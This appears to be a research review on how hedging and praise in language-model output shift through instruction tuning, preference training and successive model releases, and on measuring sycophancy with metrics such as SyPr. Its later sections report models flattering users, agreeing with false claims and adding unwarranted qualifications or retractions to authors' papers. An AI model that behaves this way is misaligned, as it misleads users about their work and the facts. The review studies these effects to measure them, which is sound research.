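| Reward model tested by Zhou and colleagues | Openings of quiz answers | Average score of −1.86, against 4.03 without a marker |
| Preference data examined by Zhou and colleagues | Mixed texts | In 4.47% of chosen and 5.02% of rejected texts |
| Six AI reviewers in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Research papers | Lower average scores from all six |
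| Three AI judges in the study by Liang and colleagues | Answers about images | Scores 0.17 to 0.20 higher |

The judges' tasks may explain the disagreement. A judge checking for false claims about an image has a reason to be lenient with "appears to be", because a hedged mistake is less wrong than one stated as fact. A reviewer looking for strong results may read the same phrase as a sign of weak evidence. A prediction about preference training therefore has to be based on the judges, instructions and answers that the developer used.

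### Other explanations for the same shift

Instruction data could change a model's stance language before preference training begins. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* surveys 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets. Expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of uncertainty in all but Tülu 3. But most markers were ambiguous in every dataset except Aya, so the true balance could be different.

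Instruction data can also pass on habits from another model's preference training. Olmo 3, for example, is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the instruction data for its Instruct version comes partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If preference training taught those models to praise users, Olmo could pick up the habit during instruction tuning. A test of Olmo would then show that the habit entered during instruction tuning, but not that it began in the GPT models' preference training.

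Something similar may happen with "wait", which models often use when they reconsider a step in their reasoning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) studies where this word comes from. It cites earlier research in which models trained to imitate another model's reasoning used "wait" far more often than models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The raters' variety of English might explain why they prefer some words. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) compared Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which were released before and after a major data annotation provider in Nigeria shut down. Chooi measured how closely the pairs of adjacent words in each model's text resembled Nigerian and US English. The base models were about equally close to both. After assistant training, Llama 2 had moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1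 away from it. The trained Llama 2 models also used fewer contractions, which Chooi links to a preference for formal language among Nigerian speakers.

This comparison involves only two generations of models, and they differ in much more than their annotators. Counts of word pairs also mix topic and grammar with stance, so the result doesn't show that Nigerian annotators changed the hedge rate. Dialect and preference training could both explain the shift, since a dialect can influence a model through raters' choices. It may also influence the model through sample answers that annotators write for instruction tuning.

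Juzek and Ward leave open whether dialect, age or the task itself explains their raters' choices. About 90% of the participants were from Africa, and there was no comparison group from elsewhere. People from any country may treat certain words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar abstracts. Showing the same 30 pairs to raters in several countries would test this directly.

Length can create an apparent preference for hedges. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models, includes a set of 1,000 preference pairs with these averages:

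| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 138.5 | 107.2 | 1.29 |
| Hedge words per answer | 6.05 | 4.43 | 1.37 |
| Hedge words per 1,000 tokens | 43.7 | 41.3 | 1.06 |

The chosen answers have 37% more hedges, but they are also longer, and their rate of hedges per word is only 6% higher. A judge that favored long answers would therefore tend to choose answers with more hedges, even if it had no preference for hedging.

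Some developers instead penalise length, which could change the kind of hedge a model uses. "It is possible that the supplier will raise prices" has nine words, while "The supplier may raise prices" and "The supplier will raise prices" each have five. A length penalty therefore discourages the first sentence but doesn't favour "will" over "may". The model might express just as much doubt as before in fewer words. Counting each type of hedge separately would reveal this change, while a list that contains "may" but not "possible" would show a rise in hedging.

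### Follow the markers from stage to stage

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can separate several of these explanations. Zhou and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind between a base version of GPT-3, an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. They gave the models quiz questions, mostly with a request to express certainty or doubt. Expressions of uncertainty outnumbered expressions of certainty in the base and instruction-tuned versions, while expressions of certainty were more common in the RLHF version.

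The timing suggests that preference training caused the shift, but the order of hedges and boosters alone doesn't show which of them changed. The order would also reverse if the model used far fewer hedges and no more boosters than before. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't rule out other differences between the versions.

Open models now allow more detailed tests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) follows two sizes of OLMo 2 through instruction tuning and DPO as they write stories. It measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible ways the model could continue at each point. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the branching factor fell by 42.3% during instruction tuning and 20.5% during DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it fell by 14.9% and 25.6%. Which stage had the larger effect depended on model size, even within one family. The branching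 factor measures diversity, not stance, but the stage that most affects hedging could also depend on model size.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows the style of fiction through four checkpoints of one model, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3. Neither is a study of hedges, boosters or praise. A stage-by-stage count of these markers seems to be missing, although the public checkpoints make it possible. The invented figures below show what it might look like for the earlier example, in which the base model used 14 hedges per 1,000 words and the instruct model 20:

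| Checkpoint | Hedges per 1,000 words | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | |
| After instruction tuning | 17 | +3 |
| After DPO | 21 | +4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 20 | −1 |

Here, preference training adds 4 points, instruction tuning adds 3, and the last stage subtracts 1. The 4 points are the effect of DPO on a model that has already had this instruction tuning, and DPO might have a different effect on another starting model. Each change also needs its own interval, calculated using the same prompts at every checkpoint.

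Two features of Olmo 3 affect how to read such a table. Its instruction-tuned checkpoint starts from a version already trained to reason step by step rather than from the base model, so the first change would include the effect of that training. The final stage uses reinforcement learning, with some rewards for verifiably correct answers, but a language model scores the answers to general chat prompts. A change in hedging at that stage could therefore still come from the scoring model's preferences. Olmo 3 also includes models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which show its effect without the earlier stages.

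For praise, the comparison should be between the instruction-tuned and DPO checkpoints. A base model may not treat a prompt as a request from a user, so its praise rate has little meaning. The two later checkpoints can both comment on the same drafts, so the effect of preference training on praise is easier to measure than the full shift from the base model.

Checkpoints show when a marker changed, but not which property of the training data changed it. Liang and colleagues come closest to answering that question. Besides the 2.3-fold rise in hedges overall, they report that "seems to be" became 4.1 times as frequent after DPO and "indicating" 3.7 times. The two versions of the model differ only in DPO, so DPO must have caused the rise. The AI judges' preference for hedges is a likely reason, but longer answers or some other effect of DPO could also have contributed.

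Training two copies of the model would help separate these possibilities. Liang and colleagues used this design to compare labelling methods, keeping the candidate answers and training settings the same and changing only the rule for choosing the preferred answer. To study hedges, a researcher could start both copies from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint and train them on different subsets of the original preference pairs. For one copy, the researcher would remove pairs until the chosen and rejected answers had the same average length and hedge rate. For the other, the researcher would remove the same number of pairs at random, so that both copies got the same amount of training.

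If the hedge rate rose from 17 to 21 in the first copy but only from 17 to 18 in the second, about 3 of the 4 points would come from the imbalance in hedges and length. Training a third copy on data balanced only for length would show how much of that comes from length. Each copy needs to be trained several times, because two runs on the same data can end with different hedge rates.

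## Track hedging and praise across model versions

Hedging and praise have changed inconsistently across model releases. When a user asks them to make a paper hold up under review, recent GPT models add many more unsupported qualifications than older ones do. Compliments rose and then fell across ChatGPT releases but barely changed between Claude releases. To measure such changes, a researcher has to keep the prompts, settings and coder the same and know which model version wrote each reply.

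### Keep everything but the model the same

Researchers should choose the prompts before a new release comes out, so that its known quirks can't influence the choice. The prompts should include several kinds of request, because hedging or praise can change in one kind but not another. Each release should get the same system prompt, temperature and length target. Many models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much text they produce to work through a problem before answering, and that has to stay the same too.

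Researchers who save every reply can use one coder for all versions. If a better coding model or hedge list appears a year later, they can recode the old replies together with the new ones.

Two replies from the same model to the same prompt can contain different numbers of hedges. Taking several replies per prompt averages out some of this variation. With *n* prompts and *k* replies to each, the 95% margin on the difference between two releases is about:

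1.96 × √((τ² + 2σ² ÷ k) ÷ n)

σ is the standard deviation of the hedge rate among replies to one prompt, and τ is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the true change in hedge rate between versions. The table uses assumed values of 10 for σ and 4 for τ, both in hedges per 1,000 words, which are plausible for replies of about 200 words.

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Replies per release | Margin, hedges per 1,000 words |
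|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.7 |

Extra replies to the same prompt don't reduce τ, so new prompts are a slightly better use of the same budget. A few repeats are still useful because they show how much a release's results vary between runs. Liao and colleagues took only one reply per prompt in their study of GPT revisions, but they later reran one set of prompts on two models. The rate of ungrounded qualifications rose from 0.72 to 0.77 per 100 words for GPT-6 Astra and fell from 0.25 to 0.20 for GPT-5.5. In their main experiment, GPT-5.5 and the next version, GPT-5.6 Sol, differed by only 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 change in each rerun and too little to count as drift.

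A control model helps separate a change in the tracked model from a change in the measurement. The safest control is an open model that the researcher runs from a saved copy, since it can't change between collection dates. Suppose a commercial model's hedge rate falls from 20 to 17 while the control's falls from 14 to 13. The control's fall must come from chance or a change in procedure, so about 1 of the commercial model's 3 points may have nothing to do with the new release. A current model from another developer shows instead whether the prompts produce the same behaviour in any recent model.

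Eight releases give seven consecutive pairs to compare, so three markers require 21 tests in one register and 105 in five. A Bonferroni correction lowers the 5% significance threshold to 0.24% for 21 tests and to 0.05% for 105. Choosing one main marker and one main register in advance keeps the correction from hiding a real change.

### One name can cover several models

The same model name can refer to different versions. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one case. The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026. At 06:00 Beijing time on 25 September, it replaced the model with a version meant to repeat itself less, but kept the same name in its developer interface. A researcher who collected half the replies on 24 September and half on 26 September would have averaged two models without knowing it.

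Xiaomi had done this before. In early 2026, it updated MiMo-V2-Flash without changing the name, and the model's score on a creative-writing test with reasoning off rose from 78.3 to 86.0 (Xiaomi, 2026). After a further update under the same name, Xiaomi (2026) reported that the model's average output on four tests of maths, science and coding was 14% to 30% shorter. From 18 June, Xiaomi redirected requests for MiMo-V2-Flash to a different model, MiMo-V2.5. The default temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and reasoning was switched on by default (Xiaomi, 2026). An unchanged program could therefore have received text from a different model under different settings.

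A dated snapshot is a name the provider ties to one version, such as ByteDance's doubao-seed-2-1-pro-260915. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently serves. According to Wu and colleagues, the alias deepseek-v4-pro pointed to a version from 13 August when they checked on 1 October. Researchers should use snapshots where they exist. Where they don't, researchers can send the same small set of prompts at the beginning and end of data collection and check whether the responses change.

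Liao and colleagues used undated model names such as gpt-5.5. Each response listed the name they had requested, but as the Xiaomi case shows, a matching name can't rule out a replacement. They did collect all the texts in a short period, between 30 September and 8 October 2026.

For each run, Wu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model name and snapshot, the time, the interface, all instructions and earlier messages, and the reasoning and sampling settings. They also advise keeping the final answer separate from the reasoning text. A "wait" or "perhaps" in the reasoning shouldn't count toward the answer's hedge rate.

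The newest model is not always a successor to the one released before it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, but Sol is a cheaper model for general use and Astra is more capable. A difference in hedging or praise between them could come from the product tier as easily as from the later release date.

### Twelve models revise the same paragraphs

Liao and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how hedging changes across releases. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers first posted before ChatGPT came out. Twenty paragraphs compare the work with earlier research, 20 state its contributions, 20 analyse results and 17 discuss implications. Eight GPT versions and four models from other developers revised each paragraph for peer review. Each model received only the paragraph and a note on where in the paper it appeared.

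A coding model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each sentence with the original paragraph. A limitation that the original mentions is grounded. Three kinds of sentence count as ungrounded qualifications:

- statements that the results do not show or establish something;
- doubts, such as a possible alternative explanation, that the original doesn't raise;
- generic restrictions such as "in the evaluated settings".

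The main measure is:

rate = 100 × sentences with an ungrounded qualification ÷ total words

In result analysis, GPT-6 Astra's rate of 1.30 means about 1.7 such sentences in a paragraph of 128 words, the average length of the originals. GPT-4o's rate of 0.04 means about one such sentence in every 20 paragraphs of that length.

This measure counts a sentence with three hedges only once and excludes grounded limitations, so it is not a hedge rate. Changing "causes" to "may contribute to" can also soften a claim without adding a qualification of these three kinds. The researchers therefore tracked the authors' claims separately. They call a claim softened if the revision weakens it or limits it to the tested settings, and retracted if the revision denies that it is true or has been shown.

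| Writer | Result analysis, per 100 words | Discussion, per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.55 | 27% | 0.6% |
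| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

Softening was already more common in GPT-5.2, ungrounded qualifications clearly increased in GPT-5.5, and frequent retractions appeared only in GPT-6 Astra. Across all four kinds of paragraph, statements about what the results don't show make up about 70% of Astra's ungrounded qualifications. Other developers' models received the same prompt and mostly stayed far below Astra, so the prompt alone doesn't produce the behaviour. Grok 4.7 came closest to an exception, matching GPT-5.6 Sol in discussion paragraphs.

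Reasoning settings probably don't explain the whole rise. GPT-5.1 and all later versions ran with high reasoning effort, yet GPT-5.1 added few qualifications. However, the "high" setting could produce more reasoning in newer models. The last step may also combine a new generation with a higher product tier, since OpenAI's current Sol model is cheaper than Astra.

The coding model seems reliable enough for differences of this size. It caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications that the researchers planted in the original paragraphs, and wrongly flagged 6% of planted claims and grounded limitations. However, another model wrote the planted sentences, so real ones may be harder to recognise. When a second coding model recoded the revisions, Astra again had the highest rate.

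### The request determines whether the drift appears

The rise disappears when models are asked only to polish the paragraphs. In that test by Liao and colleagues, all 12 models had rates between 0.02 and 0.06, close to the authors' 0.04.

To find the trigger, the researchers gave a smaller group of models nine versions of the request. Telling the model that the paragraph was for a top conference had no effect when the request was still to polish it. Asking it to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect and led even GPT-4o to add qualifications. Asking it to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect, although that also implies a review.

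However, the effect also appears when the request doesn't mention review. Asking Astra to make the paragraph "scientifically accurate" produced a rate of 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the peer-review request in the same run. Any request to check the claims seems to be enough to produce the effect, and mentioning a reviewer's concerns increases it.

In a second task, the models wrote the paragraphs themselves from a list of a paper's methods and results, with no original to revise and no mention of review. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0.09 in discussion paragraphs, compared with 0.98 for Astra. The change in GPT-5.5 therefore appears mainly when it revises someone else's claims, while Astra also qualifies its own conclusions.

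The rate of qualifications per 100 words can fall while the number per paragraph rises. In another experiment, each model reviewed and revised its own paragraph three times in a row. Astra's rate of ungrounded qualifications fell from 1.87 per 100 words after the first round to 1.67 after the third, but the average number per paragraph rose from 4.6 to 5.2 because the paragraphs became longer.

### Are the added qualifications justified?

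A model given only one paragraph can't determine whether the rest of the paper supports a qualification, so two PhD students checked some of Astra's revisions against the full papers. Liao and colleagues chose revisions written to address a reviewer's concerns, which had the most retractions. The sample contained 46 claims that the coding model had marked as retracted and 12 that it had not.

The students agreed that Astra had changed 48 of the 58 claims. Both judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. In one warranted change, Astra withdrew the claim that a method worked better on some datasets because their texts were simpler. The paper had not separated text length from other differences between the datasets. In one unnecessary change, Astra wrote that the evidence did not show how much certain summaries simplified the research, although the paper's readability scores did show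 this.

Only 18 of the changes were retractions according to both students, so the 7.9% in the table is probably too high by their standard. None of the 18 involved a claim that both students considered supported.

The students rated the added qualifications less favorably. Of 60 from Astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. The redundant ones added nothing for a careful reader, often because the authors had already hedged the claim. Astra's caution is thus partly useful correction and partly padding, and the overall rate counts both together.

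Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still scored Astra's revisions addressing reviewers' concerns 1.22 points higher out of 10 than its polished versions. When another model removed only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revisions by four models, the average score fell by 0.82 points. Lost content may explain part of that drop, because scores fell by 0.41 in the third of cases with the least text removed and by 1.24 in the third with the most.

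This seems to conflict with the finding by Macharla Vasu and colleagues that AI reviewers give hedged papers lower scores. But the reviewers in the GPT study saw only one paragraph and were told to judge whether its claims matched its evidence, which favours a sentence that narrows a claim.

Four PhD students read 20 paragraphs, each in either Astra's polished version or its revision to address reviewers' concerns. They rated the revisions harder to read, averaging 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading against 5.75 for the polished versions. Their average rating of how certain the authors seemed was also lower for the revisions, at 3.38 out of 5 against 4.35. Four people are too few to represent readers generally. They also never saw a revision with only the qualifications removed, so other changes may have affected their ratings.

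### Approval and admiration after GPT-4o

Mansfield and colleagues measured something closer to praise. Their corpus contains 8,290 human texts in six registers and continuations of them by 12 models. They used a GoEmotions classifier to label the sentences, which gave these results for academic writing:

| Writer | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 88.6% |
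| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 84.1% |

GPT-5 Mini is less effusive than the earlier model on every measure. Its approval rate is 15.4 percentage points lower but still about twice the human rate, while its admiration rate is slightly below the human rate. Whether it "still overpraises" therefore depends on the label, and GoEmotions classifiers often get approval wrong.

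The difference in model tier could explain some or all of the change that Mansfield and colleagues present as an effect of model updates, because GPT-4o was a full-sized model and GPT-5 Mini is a small, cheaper one. Comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5, or the two generations' mini models with each other, would be a fairer test.

Academic prose also has no user to flatter, so the fall in approval and admiration doesn't show that the later model praises users less.

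### Compliments and engagement in ChatGPT and Claude

Replies to real users' questions provide better evidence about praise. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each of 40 traits, an AI annotator compared each reply with GPT-4o's reply to the same prompt and chose the one that showed the trait more, or neither if the trait didn't apply.

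They score each trait with a measure called strength, which multiplies a version of Cohen's kappa by the share of prompts where the annotator made a choice. Because their kappa assumes 50% agreement by chance, the product simplifies to:

strength = (times the annotator chose the tested model − times it chose GPT-4o) ÷ all comparisons

A strength of 0.20 for compliments means the annotator chose the tested model about 100 more times than GPT-4o in 500 comparisons. It doesn't give the number of compliments in either model's replies, so it isn't a praise rate. GPT-4o's strength is 0 by definition.

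Findeis and colleagues ran the comparison with two annotators. In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second from Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Release | More polite | Engages more with the user | Compliments the question | More confident statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.18 / −0.15 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.20 / 0.26 | 0.13 / −0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.28 / −0.51 | −0.01 / −0.36 | −0.10 / −0.13 | −0.12 / 0.44 |
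| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.23 / −0.57 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.00 / −0.02 | 0.01 / 0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.22 / −0.24 | −0.08 / −0.12 | −0.07 / −0.08 | 0.00 / 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.10 / −0.21 | 0.12 / 0.32 | −0.02 / 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.23 / −0.37 | 0.08 / 0.29 | −0.05 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.15 / −0.36 | 0.27 / 0.42 | −0.01 / −0.01 | 0.20 / 0.29 |

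Both annotators found that compliments and engagement fell sharply from GPT-5 Chat to GPT-5.1 Chat and partly recovered in GPT-5.3 Chat. Politeness also fell in GPT-5.1 Chat. The Claude models changed less. Engagement was higher in Opus 4.7 than in 3.7 Sonnet, but their compliments stayed close to GPT-4o's level.

The results for confidence depend on the annotator model. From GPT-5 Chat to GPT-5.1 Chat, confident statements became less common according to Gemini and much more common according to Claude. The annotator models also disagree on whether GPT-5 Chat was more or less polite than GPT-4o. Two human annotators barely agreed beyond chance on whether politeness or confidence applied to a pair of replies, with kappas of 0.09 and 0.10. A count of boosters would be a useful check on the confidence result.

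Length may account for some of the fall in compliments. Both annotators gave GPT-5.1 Chat a strength of −0.85 for verbosity, so its replies were nearly always shorter and had less room for compliments.

For each trait, the researchers also measured the largest difference between any two releases from the same developer. The average over 40 traits was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, so ChatGPT's style looks about twice as unstable. Much of that gap comes from four closely related traits: verbosity, conciseness, structured formatting, and bold or italic text. Without them, the averages are about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.09 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. ChatGPT still changed the most, but more of its extra instability comes from length and layout than from stance.

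Two versions of the same release can differ more than successive releases do. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena at about the time it released the public model. The experimental version had a strength of 0.92 for compliments when compared directly with the public one. Anyone who measured praise on the Arena version and reported the result for "Llama 4 Maverick" would have badly misdescribed the model people could download.

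### Several directions of drift

Trends in hedging and praise vary by developer, marker and task. When asked to check claims, newer GPT models qualify their statements much more than older ones. In ordinary replies, GPT models' compliments increased and then decreased across versions. Gemini models went from praising much more than GPT-4o to praising only slightly more. Relative to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strength of 0.55 or 0.49 for compliments, depending on the annotator, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.03 or 0.14.

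The latest models compared from all three developers were fairly close to GPT-4o on compliments, which Findeis and colleagues describe as convergence. The reference point is a single GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024, so the result doesn't show that the models now praise as much as people do.

There is little comparable evidence for newer models. Wu and colleagues, who searched until 1 October 2026, found mostly user reports and developers' own tests. In one such test, Anthropic had an automated system audit Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 about 4,000 times each for excessive praise, agreement or apology. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60. That may be a small improvement, but the score combines praise with agreement, and Wu and colleagues could not obtain the confidence intervals.

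### Intended redesign or side effect

If a developer announces a change before anyone measures it, the announcement is useful evidence that the change was intended. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic said Opus 5.5 would use less jargon and put the main point earlier, and that OpenAI aimed to reduce stock terms and unneeded detail in GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Shorter introductions would fit those aims. A change in hedges or praise would need a separate explanation, although it could result from the same redesign if, for example, the deleted introductions had contained most of the compliments.

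Researchers can test that explanation by comparing replies of similar length, or by counting praise only in the first two sentences of each reply. If GPT-5.1 Chat still gave fewer compliments, shorter replies alone would not explain the fall.

Another clue is that a side effect often spreads beyond the setting the developer had in mind. OpenAI rewarded goblin metaphors in one optional personality, but they spread beyond it. A developer may also reverse a change once users notice it, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

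The evidence on defensive writing is less clear. A developer might well want a model to correct overstated claims, but is unlikely to want redundant qualifications that make a paper harder to read. The qualifications could be a by-product of training the model to correct overstatement. Liao and colleagues observed only the models' output, so they can't tell which part of training was responsible. OpenAI could find out by comparing checkpoints or retraining a model without the suspected reward.

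Xiaomi's replacement of MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 06:00 on 25 September would make a good test because the company had a narrow purpose, which was to stop the model from repeating identical calls to software tools. If the hedge rate in ordinary replies changed at the switch, that would very probably be a side effect. The test requires replies to the same prompts from before and after the switch, but requests using that model name no longer reach the original version.

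## Test whether praise and hedging indicate sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement, validation or praise that the facts or the user's work do not warrant, so counting markers can't establish it alone. Someone also has to judge whether the user deserved the praise. Hedges are weaker evidence than praise, because "might" can express real doubt, soften a correction or avoid making one. However, training a model to sound warmer can make it accept more false claims, so a sudden rise in praise is a good reason to check for sycophancy.

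### Praise and false agreement can occur separately

Suppose a user has written a sales summary that says sales rose by 50%, from 40 units to 50, and asks whether it is ready to send. The rise is actually 25%. These four replies are invented:

| | Accepts the false figure | Corrects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great summary, and it's ready to send." | "Great summary, but the rise is 25%, not 50%." |
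| No praise | "Yes, it's ready to send." | "Not yet. The rise is 25%, not 50%." |

A praise counter flags both replies in the top row, so it misses one of the two replies that accept the mistake and flags one that corrects it. The praise in that correction may be deserved if the rest of the summary is good.

Praise can be a poor sign of false agreement in an individual reply, even when the two tend to occur together. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies contain false agreement, and that praise appears in 60% of those and 40% of the other 900. Then 420 replies contain praise (60 + 360), and 60 of them (14%) contain false agreement. Among the 580 replies without praise, 40 (7%) contain false agreement. False agreement is about twice as common in replies with praise, but six out of seven of those replies contain none.

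For this reason, Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of replies that contain any recurring pattern and the share in which a rater judges that pattern unnecessary or inappropriate. A word list can supply only the first rate.

### Praise and agreement inside models

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether the two behaviours are also separate inside language models. They used simple sums and factual claims, and kept only the items that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that ignorance couldn't explain any later agreement with a user's wrong answer. They compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise such as "You are brilliant".

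Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged these numbers over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not. Adding the resulting "direction" to the model's numbers while it writes should strengthen the behaviour. If praise and false agreement shared one mechanism, strengthening either would also strengthen the other.

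| Model | Behaviour strengthened | Change in that behaviour, percentage points | Largest change in another behaviour, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The figures are averages over all the layers where the researchers intervened. The separation is clear in Qwen but less clear for praise in Llama.

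This is good evidence that either praise or false agreement can change without much change in the other. It doesn't show how often the two occur together in ordinary use, because the researchers added the praise to the examples and varied it independently of whether the claim was true. They also didn't distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. Earlier researchers had adjusted "sycophancy" as a single trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this by noting that a direction learned from mixed examples can shift several behaviours at once. Training that rewards both praise and agreement could also shift both at once.

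The researchers also tried harder questions about popular misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport. Before any intervention, 49.8% of Qwen's answers agreed with the user's misinformation. This test has no praise-style responses, so a praise counter would probably have found nothing wrong. (Some of the answers may have been honest mistakes, since the researchers did not check here what the model knew.)

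### SyPr: how much praise is too much

False agreement is easy to define when there is a correct answer. Deciding when praise is excessive is harder, and Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, propose a measure called SyPr for this purpose. It has three steps:

1. **Observed praise.** A language model finds each sentence that praises the user and sorts it by target: the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It also rates the intensity from 0 to 1, with remarks like "That's correct" at the bottom. The intensities for each target add up to P.
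2. **Warranted praise.** V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the user's expected ability, both from 0 to 1. A correct answer to a maths problem has a V of 1 and a wrong one 0, while a moral argument has its score on a grading rubric. GPT-5.4 estimates E from information about the user and four sample questions. The warranted praise for each target is W = 3.22 × σ(−1.34 + 4.23 × (V − E)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). W therefore rises when users do better than expected, but never above 3.22.
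3. **Excess praise.** The excess for each target is P − W, or 0 if W is larger. SyPr is the weighted sum of the three excesses, with weights of 0.33 for person, 0.15 for process and 0.27 for outcome.

The researchers judged for themselves whether the praise in a set of replies was excessive. They then fitted the constants to those judgments, pushing scores towards 0 for replies without excessive praise and above 0.05 for replies with it.

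Suppose a user offers a moral argument with a quality of 0.4, and the model replies, "That's a strong argument. Your point about promises is genuinely insightful." Both sentences praise the outcome. If their intensities are 0.5 and 0.8, P is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3.

| User | Expected ability (E) | V − E | Warranted (W) | Excess | SyPr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old | 0.1 | +0.3 | 1.55 | 0 | 0 |
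| University student | 0.4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Ethics professor | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.31 |

The reply and its praise rate are the same in each case, but SyPr treats the praise as appropriate for the child and excessive for the two adults.

The formula gives each target its own allowance, which can produce odd results. If the student's reply had 0.65 of outcome praise and 0.65 of process praise, neither amount would exceed 0.67, so the score would be 0 even though the praise totaled 1.3.

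W is an upper limit on praise, not the amount a user ought to get, because the human labels record whether praise was excessive but not whether there was too little. In the tenth of cases that warranted the most praise, W averaged 8.12 in total and GPT-5.4's observed praise averaged at most 1.87, but that gap doesn't show that GPT-5.4 praised good work too little.

### How well SyPr matches human judgment

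Vennemeyer and colleagues had two of their team label 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and tested SyPr on labels they had not used to fit it. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen reply with excessive praise scores higher than a randomly chosen reply without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1. They also recruited two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, and gave them a definition of praise but no training in the method.

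| Measure | AUROC, researchers' labels | AUROC, teachers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| SyPr | 0.919 | 0.843 |
| Observed praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| Earlier measures of social sycophancy | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5.4 as a general judge of sycophancy | 0.700 | 0.699 |

Observed praise alone accounts for about two thirds of SyPr's lead over the general judge on the researchers' labels, so measuring praise carefully is useful even without information about the user. But here a language model reads each sentence and rates how intense its praise is, and a simple word list would probably do worse.

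The benefit of adding context may also be smaller for a new model. When the researchers fitted SyPr to Claude's replies and tested it on GPT-5.4's, its AUROC was only 0.014 higher than that of observed praise. With the models swapped, the difference was 0.030.

The two researchers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.742. The teachers agreed less, with a kappa of 0.581 between themselves and an average of 0.454 with the researchers. Lack of training may explain some of the disagreement, but the teachers may also have had different ideas about how much encouragement people deserve. Part of SyPr's 0.919 therefore reflects how well it learned the researchers' own standard. The 0.843 is a better guide to how it would perform for someone else.

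### Which models overpraise, and when

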